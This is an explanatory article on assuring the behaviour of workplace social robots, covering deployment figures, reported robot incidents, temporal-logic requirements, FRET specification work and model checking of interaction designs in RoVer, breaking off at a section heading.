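# Assuring the behaviour of social robots in workplaces: proof, testing and monitoring of robot programs

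## What a social robot's program is and what a guarantee about it means

A social robot is a robot whose task includes interacting with people, through speech, gaze, gesture or just movement among them. In a workplace it may greet visitors at a reception desk and lead them to the lift, carry post around an office or linen around a hospital, or pass a part to a worker at a bench. The robot program is the high-level software that chooses the robot's next action (greet, wait, drive to room 12, let go of the part). It runs for hours or days on noisy sensor readings, among people whose behaviour nobody controls. Assurance means showing that such a program does what its owners intend and avoids what they do not want. Engineers do this with mathematical proof, simulation, trials with people and monitoring in service, which give quite different kinds of guarantee.

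### Robots at work in 2026

Simpler versions of these machines are already common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of professional service robots (machines for commercial use, excluding factory arms and household robots) at almost 250,000 in 2025. Nearly half of them, 117,500, transport goods. Hospitality robots are the second-largest group, and most of those guide people, serve at information points or provide telepresence. The federation, a trade body, takes its numbers from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also gives no separate figure for hospitals or offices, so the number of these robots that share space with staff is unknown.

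Humanoids get far more attention than their numbers warrant. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, a year in which factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The federation adds that current applications often need a remote human operator. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives a much higher humanoid figure, with about 18,000 Chinese shipments in 2025 and 62,500 expected for 2026. The two counts are hard to compare because the federation includes only full-size machines meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. Many of the others are probably not in workplaces, since *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites industry data that place most humanoids in labs and showrooms.

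The humanoids already at work mostly handle parts. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids have loaded and moved more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98 percent, City News Service reports. They need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15. Volvo's humanoids in Ghent are still learning to place components in fixtures, and the target for production use is mid-2027, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*. The logistics company GXO may deploy up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

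Contact with the public is more common in hospitality. Xinhua's *Meet a robot waiter at APEC 2026 media center* (2026) shows a robot that hands out drinks and snacks and tidies tables at an international summit. China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026) describes robots that poured tea and answered children's questions at a theme park.

A figure like ZhaoFeng's 98 percent is useful, but it is a frequency measured in one workshop, and it doesn't show what happened in the remaining cases. A part that lands crooked in a fixture counts as the same failure as a part that lands on somebody's foot.

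### How a robot can misbehave with every component in order

Robot software usually has three layers. Perception turns raw readings from cameras, microphones and laser scanners into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "door open" or "person at 1.2 metres". Decision-making takes these descriptions and selects the next action; this layer is the robot program. Motion control converts "drive to room 12" into wheel speeds, many times a second, and brakes for obstacles. (In some newer robots a single learned network does the work of several layers, which brings problems of its own.)

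A hypothetical robot delivers parcels in an office. Its perception layer marks a room as occupied if it has detected speech or anyone walking there in the last sixty seconds. Its program sends it to the recipient's room unless that room is marked as occupied, and its motion control must get it through the doorway without touching anyone. One morning, eight people start a meeting with ten minutes of silent reading. After a minute, the perception layer clears the mark, as designed. The program then sends the robot in, motion control steers it between two chairs without touching anyone, and the robot interrupts the meeting to announce a parcel.

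Each layer would pass a test against its own requirements, because the fault is a mismatch between the layers. The designers of the perception layer used "occupied" to mean recent sound or movement, but the programmer took it to mean that people were using the room.

In a similar incident early in 2026, a humanoid robot knocked plates and chopsticks off a table while dancing at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). In The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*, an employee explained that someone had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space; the damage was a few spilled sauces. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) also reports that staff blamed human error. Haidilao said the robot "was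 not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. Its moves were preprogrammed, and it stood closer to a table than usual because a guest had asked for that.

The company has an obvious interest in this version, but neither its account nor the staff's involves a broken part. They differ only over whether the damage happened because someone pressed the wrong button or because the robot was in the wrong place. The dance needed free space, and apparently nothing in the robot checked for it. The robot was also hard to stop. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes an employee holding on to the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app.

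In July 2026 John Keilman, reporting for Mint from a trade fair in Chicago, mentioned both a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant (most likely the one in Cupertino) and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) places the kick at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. The boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. NDTV gives no technical cause, so the kick may have been a fault or part of a routine performed too close to the audience.

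Makers of humanoid robots told Keilman that they knew of no one the robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the makers know only about the incidents they have heard of, few of the robots have been in service, and only for a short time, and some of them work behind Plexiglas. The robots are also getting heavier, with some close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and standards for what happens when one loses its balance are still being prepared.

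### States, traces and two kinds of property

To prove anything about the office robot, an engineer needs an exact description of what can happen. A *state* consists of the values, at one moment, of all the variables the engineer has chosen to track. If the variables are the robot's position (dock, corridor or meeting room), whether a meeting is on, and whether the robot carries a parcel, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. A *transition system* consists of the states, the ones in which the system may start, and the transitions from each state to the states that can come next. Some transitions are the robot's actions, such as entering the room or unloading. People cause others, such as the start or end of a meeting.

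A *trace* is one possible course of events, an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in a starting state and follows a transition at every step. It is infinite because a robot program has no planned end. If a robot stops for good, its last state repeats forever. The system satisfies a requirement if all its traces do, including the unlikely ones.

Requirements come in two basic kinds. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. A finite stretch of a trace is enough to show a violation, because once the robot has rolled into the meeting, nothing later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch can show a violation, because the parcel might still arrive later. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020), a review of formal methods for robots among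 people, illustrates both with an aircraft's control system, which must never be in take-off and landing mode at once and must eventually reach cruise altitude.

"Safety" in this sense covers more than protection from injury, since never interrupting a speaker is also a safety property. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a robot that never leaves its dock enters no meetings and bumps into nobody. The review makes the same point about a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which may never happen. Specifications therefore also need liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. In an office, people will want the parcel within ten minutes, not just eventually. Adding that deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because the robot has violated it once ten minutes pass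 without a delivery.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas combine simple facts that are true or false in a state, such as *meeting* or *inRoom*, using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then) and four operators for time. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Holds at a given moment if | Example |
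|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later moment | G(meeting → ¬inRoom): whenever a meeting is on, the robot is outside the room |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later moment | F atDock: the robot gets to its dock sooner or later |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next moment | G(stopPressed → X ¬moving): one step after anyone presses stop, the robot stands still |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that | gripping U workerHolds: the robot keeps its grip until the worker has hold of the part |

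F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. The operators can also be nested. For example, G(request → F delivered) requires a delivery after every request, while F delivered alone requires only one delivery in the robot's entire run.

The handover formula has a safety part (the robot does not let go before the worker has hold) and a liveness part (the worker eventually takes hold). A programmer can be responsible for the safety part but not the liveness part, because no robot program can make a worker reach out.

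### What a guarantee depends on

The meeting-room formula has the same problem. Even if the program contains a strict rule never to enter while a meeting is on, the system does not satisfy G(meeting → ¬inRoom). In a four-state counterexample, the robot is at its dock, then in the corridor, then in the empty room, and then people come in and start a meeting while it is still there.

One way out is to weaken the requirement. The formula G((meeting ∧ ¬inRoom) → X ¬inRoom) only forbids the robot to enter during a meeting, and a further formula could oblige it to leave if a meeting catches it inside. The alternative is to keep the original requirement and assume something about people, namely that nobody starts a meeting while the robot is in the room. Let each transition change one thing at a time. The proof is then short:

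1. At the start the robot is at its dock, so the requirement holds.
2. From a state in which it holds, only two transitions could break it. Either the robot enters during a meeting, which the program's rule excludes, or a meeting starts with the robot inside, which the assumption excludes.
3. So the requirement holds in every state that the system can reach.

This establishes only that the robot stays out of meetings if people keep to the assumption. If they do not, the guarantee is still formally true, but it no longer rules out the robot entering a meeting. Engineers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues see the formalization of human conduct as one of the field's open problems. People grow less cautious around a machine as they get used to it, and there is no model of a "typical" human. In their review, Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it unrealistic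 to verify a complete human-robot system. They favour formal models partly because engineers have to write down their assumptions, which lets others see the limits of a guarantee. At Haidilao, there seems to have been an assumption of free space around the dancing robot, but nothing enforced it.

The guarantee also depends on the model. In the proof, the program's rule refers to *meeting*, a fact about the world, but the actual robot has only its mark for "occupied". During the silent reading, the robot is in the room even though the proof is still valid. An engineer could find this problem before the robot goes into service by adding the sensor reading to the model as a separate variable that may differ from the truth. The model then has 24 states, and the requirement fails again, this time because the sensor can miss a meeting.

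*Verification* establishes whether a model or program satisfies its specification, while *validation* checks whether the specification and the finished system are what people need. A robot that stays out of every meeting passes verification against G(meeting → ¬inRoom), but it will also leave the coffee for a board meeting in the corridor. A proof would not reveal this problem, because the program satisfies the formula and the error is in the formula itself. Some needs are difficult to express in a formula at all. According to the review, a robot must be perceived as safe as well as be safe, and a description of physical positions does not capture requirements such as not helping a person too much.

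### Four families of method

In a review published in 2021, Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques into four families, all of which start from a specification.

*Synthesis* generates the controller automatically from the specification. For the office robot, an engineer would supply the formulas for meetings and deliveries and the assumptions about people. An algorithm would then either construct a program that satisfies the formulas under those assumptions or find that none exists.

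*Formal verification* examines an existing design mathematically. Model checking explores every state the model can reach, while theorem proving works by deduction from axioms. Verification produces either a proof that covers every behaviour of the model or a counterexample, such as the meeting that starts around the robot. Engineers can use a counterexample to correct the design or the specification.

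*Runtime monitoring* checks the robot while it works, rather than checking its design. If a monitor detects a violation or a departure from expected behaviour, it can shut the robot down or switch it to a safe mode.

*Testing* means running the system in selected situations, in simulation or in the real world, and comparing its behaviour with the specification. Engineers use coverage measures to track how much of the relevant behaviour their tests have exercised.

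The review lists the families in this order because exhaustiveness and the computation required fall from synthesis to testing, while the realism and complexity that a method can handle tend to rise. This is mostly because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so forty variables give more than a trillion. To cover every course of events, a model has to leave out most of the world. The robot's position becomes one of three places, and a person only starts and ends meetings. A simulator can include walking speeds, glare on the glass wall and a visitor who stops halfway through a door, but only for as many runs as there is time for, and a thousand runs without a collision do not rule one out in the next.

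Runtime monitoring is slightly hard to place in the ranking. It is more realistic than any simulator because it involves real people and real sensors. But it covers only the current run, and it may detect a violation too late to prevent it, for example when the robot is already among the chairs.

Tests also vary in how realistic they are. When ZhaoFeng's humanoids first came into the workshop, they could not grip the parts steadily, and it took about 15,000 training grasps to correct this. City News Service lists oil on the floor, people moving about and changing light as disturbances that laboratory work reproduces badly. A model checker would also have missed these disturbances unless someone had included them in the model.

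Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough in practice. Model-based testing, one of the methods they describe, combines two of the families because engineers run the real system to check whether it conforms to the formal model. For the office robot, such a test would have to include a room full of people who sit still and say nothing.

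## Stating what the robot must and must not do

A hospital that buys a delivery robot wants it to bring the linen without hurting anyone or annoying the nurses. Verification tools can't work with goals stated this way, so engineers have to turn them into formulas. They list the tasks and the people involved, work out what could go wrong, write a requirement for each hazard, translate the requirements into temporal logic, and check that they are consistent with one another. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) documents most of these steps for a robot that helps a person get dressed. An office robot would raise much the same problems.

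### From tasks to hazards

In the dressing task, the robot identifies the garment, prepares it, approaches the user, gets the user's arm into it and completes the task. An earlier team had examined what could go wrong in these stages. They considered human errors, both those specific to one stage and those that can happen at any time. For the robot, they applied five guide words to the parts of a system model: omission, commission, early, late and value.

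The guide words also work for an office robot that announces parcels. The robot might fail to announce a parcel (omission), announce one it does not have (commission), speak before it reaches the desk (early) or after the recipient has left (late), or give the wrong name (value). The guide words are good for finding departures from the intended behaviour, but less useful for questioning whether that behaviour is right. For example, none of the five obviously applies if the robot announces the right parcel to the right person on time, but that person is on the phone.

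For the dressing robot, the hazards led to 146 requirements in ordinary English.

### From a hazard to a formula

Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote all 146 in FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order, and FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic.

| Field | What it states | Example from the dressing robot |
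|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | in detectionMode |
| Condition | What triggers it | upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component (compulsory) | Which part of the system is responsible | Robot |
| "Shall" (compulsory) | That the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response has to be | with probability ≥ 0.9 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 30 seconds |
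| Response (compulsory) | What must become true | satisfy motion_stopped |

For the hazard "User obstructs path", the analysts recommended that the robot track the user's position, give a warning when the user reaches a set limit, "and/or" have an emergency stop. Because of the "and/or", a robot that does only one of these things arguably complies, so the researchers split the recommendation into three requirements. The robot must pause and remind the user to keep still if it detects a potential collision, alert a user who moves out of its operating range, and make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision. The requirement to pause is written in FRETISH as "When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued".

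Let *c* stand for the detection of a potential collision and *r* for the response, which is the pause together with the reminder. FRET takes "when" to mean the moment at which the condition becomes true, so the formula has two parts:

(c → r) ∧ G((¬c ∧ X c) → X r)

The left part covers a potential collision at the start, and the right part covers any that arises later. "Immediately" means in the same step of the model. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the physical robot reacts without delay.

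Under the formula, "when" applies only at the step where *c* becomes true, which is easy to miss in the English. If the user's arm stays in the way for ten steps, the robot must pause at the first but may move again at the second without violating this requirement (though another may forbid it). "Whenever" in place of "when" would give G(c → r), which keeps the robot still for all ten steps. But if userReminderIssued stands for the act of speaking, the robot would also have to say "please keep still" ten times. The engineer probably wants "whenever" for the pause and "when" for the reminder, and so needs two sentences.

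Vague words were a bigger obstacle. The researchers turned "timely" into 5 ticks of the model's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in others, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions into a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can show that a number is missing but cannot supply it, so these numbers came from an expert's experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. A threshold of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. That seems lenient for a machine that pulls a sleeve over somebody's arm, but stating a number lets people debate whether it is strict enough.

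The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert, and produced 117 distinct requirements. The number fell because different hazards often led to the same requirement. The rule about pausing, for example, was identical to one from another stage of the task. The researchers recorded both hazards, so that anyone who later wants to change the rule can see everything it protects against.

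Of the 117 requirements, 82 use the timing "immediately" or "before". One of them requires the robot to dress the user correctly before the task counts as complete. In LTL this is ¬(¬correct U complete), which rules out any run in which the task completes without the user first being dressed correctly. A robot that never completes the task also satisfies this formula. Only three requirements use "eventually", and four give no timing, which FRET also interprets as "eventually". An alert with no stated timing can therefore come an hour late and still satisfy its formula.

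The English requirements did not translate fully into FRET. They describe values as "valid", "accurate", "correct" or "safe", and the expert explained that a correct value must also be valid and accurate, but FRET cannot express this relation. One requirement also cannot include another by reference, so changing a shared phrase means editing every copy, although an extension of FRET addresses this. The translation also lost the robot's duty to listen for speech while it gives audio feedback. That requirement and the requirement to stop the feedback when the user speaks became the same formula, which covers only stopping.

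### Conflicts and empty requirements

Requirements that look sensible individually can be impossible to satisfy together. FRET therefore includes a realisability check, which tests whether any program could satisfy the whole set whatever the user and the surroundings do. Chakraborty and colleagues ran it separately on each category of requirements and found a conflict about spoken commands. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Another requires it to use several modalities (such as a screen or gestures as well as speech) before confirming an incomplete spoken command. When an incomplete command is also ambiguous, as it usually is, the robot has to confirm it immediately but also wait until it has used several modalities.

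The researchers proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot also uses several modalities before confirming in ambiguous or risky cases. They repeated the check but did not report the result. In several categories the check also failed at the first moment, because the set doesn't specify the starting state of the robot and the user. The tool timed out on some groups of requirements and crashed in one case. It also ignores probabilities, so it treats "with probability above 0.9" as "always". The 117 requirements are precise, but nobody has shown that a robot could satisfy them all.

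A requirement can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. G(meeting → ¬inRoom) is true of any model in which no meeting ever starts, perhaps because a programmer forgot to connect the sensor. Checking G(meeting → false) detects this problem, because that formula is true only if meetings never occur in the model. If it is true, the original result is no evidence of how the robot behaves during meetings.

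*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls a rule vacuously conflicting if triggering it in any situation violates some rule. For example, suppose one rule requires a robot to greet every visitor aloud and another forbids it to speak in the lobby, where all visitors arrive. The robot can follow both rules only if nobody visits. The paper belongs to a line of research on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, which engineers write in the form "when trigger then response".

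Other conflicts arise only in particular situations, and people tend to overlook these. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for finding them. In one example, a rule about a person lying on the floor clashes with a rule about a smoke alarm if the alarm goes off and the person has not consented to a call to the emergency services. The tool also checks for redundant rules, for rule sets so strict that they exclude something the robot is supposed to do, and for rule sets so loose that a robot can obey them and still do something undesirable. To test whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a course of events that breaks only that rule, and the rule is redundant if none exists.

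*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends removing vacuous conflicts first, because any situation that triggers a rule with a vacuous conflict also shows up as a situational conflict. It recommends removing redundancies last, because they do the least harm. A tool can find all these faults, but it cannot decide whether consent or the smoke alarm should take priority.

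### What teamwork adds to physical safety

Hazard analysis starts from harm, so it can miss requirements whose violation hurts nobody. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for these in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. They screened 72 documents, kept 14 (technical standards, reports and research papers), and extracted 361 requirements for people and robots working on a shared task. They then adjusted the categories of a NASA standard until every requirement fit, ending with six categories and 21 subcategories. The table shows how many requirements fall into each category for this collection, a second collection and the dressing robot.

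| Category | Typical concern | Original 361 | Second 448 | Dressing 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | The person can see what state the robot is in | 56 | 70 | 11 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and who may restart the robot | 59 | 62 | 10 |
| Communication and decision support | Alerts, explanations and advice | 100 | 131 | 42 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Safe workspaces, safe modes, shutdown | 61 | 60 | 48 |
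| Team performance monitoring | Noticing tiredness or poor performance | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What the robot can do and what people may or may not do | 76 | 104 | 34 |

Only 61 of the original 361 requirements are about safety and risk. Most of the others concern whether people know what the robot is doing, whether they can influence it and whose turn it is to act. One requires an automated system to indicate whether it or the operator is expected to perform an operation at a given time. A robot can violate this requirement without touching anyone, and a parcel may then be left behind because the operator assumed the robot had taken it.

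Five specialists reviewed the taxonomy and found it coherent and practical. The researchers then tried it on the second collection, which had 448 requirements from 19 other sources. They found that 412 fitted a subcategory, and the other 36 fitted one of the six broad categories but no subcategory. This is decent evidence that the taxonomy is useful, though the same group did the sorting, and categories this broad will fit most requirements.

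The gaps are probably more useful to practitioners than the categories. Of the 448 requirements, one covers recovery from failure, three cover starting or restarting the robot, and four cover overriding it or shutting it down. None of those four is among the 62 requirements from social and service robotics, though an override or shutdown control would have helped staff at the restaurant in Cupertino when their robot would not stop dancing.

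The taxonomy covers social conduct less fully. Mavridou and colleagues kept only requirements that support coordinated roles or shared responsibility, so rules for a robot that only shares a corridor with people may fall outside it. Another 21 requirements, about the robot's social presentation and keeping people engaged, matched none of the subcategories. The specialists all considered monitoring the human partner essential but difficult. A robot can measure how fast someone works much more easily than what they intend or have understood.

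### One robot on two kinds of ward

Social requirements depend on the setting far more than collision avoidance does. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed how hospital staff worked with an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on post-partum units integrated it into their work and social life, but on medical units it got in the way and staff resisted it. Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018), in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, quote the study as describing the robot's way of seeking attention as "disruptive" where staff could not easily be interrupted and "friendly" where they could.

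An engineer could use FRET's scope field to write one rule for the medical units and another for the post-partum units. This would help, but the robot's location is only a rough guide to whether it is a good time to speak. Separate rules would also leave other problems unsolved. Mutlu and Forlizzi report that clutter and traffic blocked the robot's path on the medical units, and that the benefits did not seem to justify using it. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that the robot kept to fixed hours and needed somebody to load the linen. Emergencies often called that person away on the oncology ward, while someone was always available on the post-natal ward. The first step of the process, listing the people involved, should therefore include those on whom the robot depends and when they are free.

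The study covers one hospital and an early robot. The robot's maker, Aethon, later used the findings to improve the design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010). But fit with hospital work is still a problem. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that robots in nursing currently suit auxiliary and background roles best, and that a larger role in patient care will depend partly on designs that match clinical workflows.

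Norms also conflict within a single setting. A robot that talks with a group should greet newcomers and say goodbye to people who leave, but Porfirio and colleagues note that doing so can interrupt the conversation. This is a situational conflict like the smoke alarm example, but it will come up several times a day. An engineer can weaken one of the norms, for example by letting the robot nod to a newcomer or wait until the speaker has finished before greeting them. Porfirio and colleagues express such norms in temporal logic so that a model checker can find violations.

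### How bad a violation is

A course of events either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. If the robot must stay 1.2 metres away from people, coming within 1.19 metres for a moment violates the requirement just as much as pinning a visitor against the wall. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want specifications that distinguish a small gaffe, such as intruding on someone's personal space, from a serious failure, such as dropping an object that the robot and a person are carrying together.

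This is fairly easy for a single quantity. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous measurements, can also express by how much a run meets or violates a requirement. For the distance rule, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 1.2 metres. The brief intrusion gets −0.01, and the visitor against the wall gets close to −1.2. Researchers have already applied this logic to handovers.

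No such scale covers different norms, because it is hard to measure an interruption and a loss of personal space in the same unit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore suggest partial orders, which rank some failures as worse than others and leave the rest unranked. For example, dropping a shared load is worse than interrupting, and interrupting may be worse than skipping a greeting, but the order can leave open whether ignoring a visitor is worse than standing too close. A robot that cannot keep all its rules can then at least avoid the failures ranked as worse. Somebody still has to draw up the ranking, and staff on two wards may well disagree about it.

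### Whether trust and politeness can be specified

A formula can refer only to what the model represents, and trust is a mental state, so engineers specify a measurable proxy that they expect to accompany it. The proxy might be a low speed near people and a wider margin than physical safety requires. Whether this makes people trust the robot has to be tested empirically, because it cannot be proved. People who trust a machine too much stop paying attention to it, so the requirement should be that trust matches the robot's reliability. To check this, an engineer would have to measure both.

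A rule against over-assistance has a similar problem. A rehabilitation robot has to keep the patient upright but otherwise leave the work to the patient, because the exercise doesn't help if the robot does it. A cap on the robot's share of the effort is easy to write down, but the right cap depends on the patient's ability, which may be lower in the evening than in the morning and may change over months. The robot can also stay under its cap when the patient has given up altogether, so meeting the cap doesn't show that the patient is exercising.

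Even a clear rule of politeness, such as not interrupting a speaker, can be hard to turn into a requirement. Suppose a hospital requires that the robot never announce itself while anyone within three metres is speaking. Engineers can verify this rule, test it and monitor it. But if the robot arrives while a nurse is on the phone, listening to a doctor, nobody within three metres is speaking, so it announces its delivery. The robot has met the requirement but still interrupted a conversation, which the requirement was meant to prevent. This example is hypothetical, but Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that relays New Scientist's report on the hospital study, quotes a nurse's answer to the robot's announcement: "Can't you see I'm on the phone?"

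The hospital can extend the rule to anyone holding a phone, but the next complaint may come from someone who is counting tablets, or who has paused while giving a family bad news. The main argument against proxies is that each repair needs another variable and usually another sensor, and the list of repairs has no obvious end. Proxies also tend to replace the need behind them, because a team whose robot has passed the check for "does not interrupt" has little reason to ask the nurses whether it interrupts them.

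The case for proxies is that nobody can test a robot against "be polite", so nobody can show that it has failed, and a supplier can always say that it was polite enough. A rule about speech within three metres fails in ways that people can see and report. On balance, engineers can specify parts of politeness and some of the conditions for trust, but not the whole of either. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) adds that if developers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, a compliant system is infeasible. If no sensor can detect whether a nurse is busy, the hospital may be better off with a robot that switches on a light instead of speaking.

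When engineers use a proxy, they should record the need it stands for next to the formula, as Chakraborty and colleagues keep each requirement linked to its hazards. They can also write down unwanted sequences of events, such as the announcement during a silent phone call, and have a tool check whether the rules permit them. This check covers only what somebody has thought of, so it works best after someone has spent time on the ward.

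## Checking the design of an interaction for every possible course

Once the requirements are written as formulas, engineers can check a design against them before the robot interacts with people. They usually do this by model checking, which searches every reachable state of a model of the design.

### How a model checker finds a violation

Suppose an office robot announces a parcel at someone's desk and must not talk over them. The requirement is G(humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking), and the check has five steps.

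1. *Build the transition systems.* The announcement has three states: not begun, in progress and finished. The person is either silent or speaking and may switch at any time.
2. *Combine them.* The robot and the person act in parallel, so the full model has a state for every pair, which makes 3 × 2 = 6. At each step, either the announcement moves on or the person switches.
3. *Negate the requirement.* A trace violates the requirement if it satisfies F(humanSpeaking ∧ robotSpeaking), so the tool looks for a trace of this kind.
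4. *Search.* From the starting state (not begun, silent), the tool follows every transition to every new state until it finds a violation or has no new states left. Here two steps are enough to reach a violation.
5. *Read the counterexample.* There are two counterexamples of this length. In one, the robot begins its announcement while the person is speaking. In the other, the person starts to speak during the announcement.

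The robot causes only the first counterexample, and the engineer can prevent it by letting the announcement begin only when the person is silent. The second arises because the formula forbids any overlap, even one the person causes. As was done earlier for meetings, the engineer can replace the formula with G((humanSpeaking ∧ ¬robotSpeaking) → X ¬robotSpeaking), which forbids the robot only from starting to speak while the person is speaking. With both changes, the search visits every reachable state without finding a violation, which proves that the new formula holds for this model.

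Liveness requirements such as F farewell need a different search, because no finite stretch of a trace can violate them. A model with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating some of those states, so the tool looks for a loop that the robot can reach and stay in without ever saying goodbye. For more complicated formulas, it turns the negated requirement into a small automaton that follows the trace, and combines this with the model as one more parallel component.

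### How quickly the states multiply

Combining parallel components multiplies their numbers of states. If each behaviour has six states, two in parallel have up to 36 combined states, four have up to 1,296 and eight have up to 1,679,616. This growth, called state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking. A house at the University of Hertfordshire where researchers test a robot assistant has more than 50 sensors. Even 50 sensors that could only be on or off would have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a tool that checked a million per second would need almost 36 years to check them all.

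Components that run one after another take much less computation to check, because their states add up instead of multiplying. Ten six-state behaviours that all run in parallel can have about 60 million states. If they run as five successive pairs, they have only 5 × 36 = 180. There are often far fewer reachable states than possible combinations, since a robot isn't handing over a parcel while it is at its dock. A good model reflects both facts and omits anything the requirement doesn't depend on.

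### A delivery robot in RoVer

Porfirio and colleagues built RoVer, a visual tool in which a designer assembles an interaction from ready-made blocks while a model checker looks for broken social norms in the background. The smallest block is a *microinteraction*, a transition system that covers both the robot's behaviour and the person's. In the block called Ask, the robot asks a question and the person may or may not answer. The designer sets the wording and the answers the robot can recognise. If the robot hears nothing, or still can't understand after asking the person to repeat the answer a few times, the block treats the person as unable to proceed.

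Microinteractions that run in parallel, such as handing over a package while making a remark, form a *group*. A group ends with the person ready, unavailable or "busy". "Busy" means that the robot can't tell whether the person is ready. Arrows between groups determine what follows each ending, and RoVer checks that every ending leads to exactly one next step.

In the example, a humanoid robot greets a recipient, confirms their identity, hands over a package and says goodbye. It has to follow five norms.

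| Norm | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Greeting | The interaction starts in the Greeter block |
| Farewell | F Farewell |
| Speech | G(humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking) |
| Gaze | G ¬(referentialGaze ∧ intimacyModulatingGaze) |
| Non-interruption | (robotSpeaking → (X ¬robotSpeaking ∨ X humanReady)) U humanReady |

Referential gaze means looking at the package during the handover, and intimacy-modulating gaze means glancing slightly aside while speaking. The robot can't do both at once. In the last formula, X refers to the next group instead of the next state, so until the person is ready, the robot must not speak in two groups in a row. Porfirio and colleagues had in mind the hospital robot that kept announcing itself to busy staff.

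The designer starts with the greeting alone. This breaks the farewell norm. It also breaks the non-interruption norm, because the person may ignore the greeting and never become ready. The designer then adds the identity check and the handover with its remark. The interaction can now end without a goodbye after either a failed identity check or the handover. The greeting can also repeat while the person ignores it. The handover and the remark need different gazes at the same time, so RoVer prompts the designer to choose which takes priority, and the designer keeps the robot's eyes on the package.

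The designer next adds a goodbye and a standby state in which the robot waits for a busy recipient. Every path now leads to the goodbye, but the goodbye block runs in parallel with a waiting block that prompts the person to speak, so the robot might talk over the reply. The designer switches off the prompt. The designer also adds another waiting group, in which the robot stays silent until it has the person's attention, and this stops the repeated greetings.

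| Stage of the design | Greeting | Farewell | Speech | Gaze | Non-interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting only | holds | violated | holds | holds | violated |
| With identity check and handover | holds | violated | holds | violated | violated |
| With goodbye and standby | holds | holds | violated | holds | violated |
| With silent waiting | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Repairing the farewell caused the violation of the speech norm, so a designer has to repeat every check after each change. The speech and gaze norms held at the first stage only because nothing ran in parallel yet. RoVer reports violations in plain sentences such as "The interaction does not end with a farewell", and can trace some of them to a particular group. It does not display the counterexample, so the designer still has to work out how the violation occurs.

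### The assumption that somebody answers

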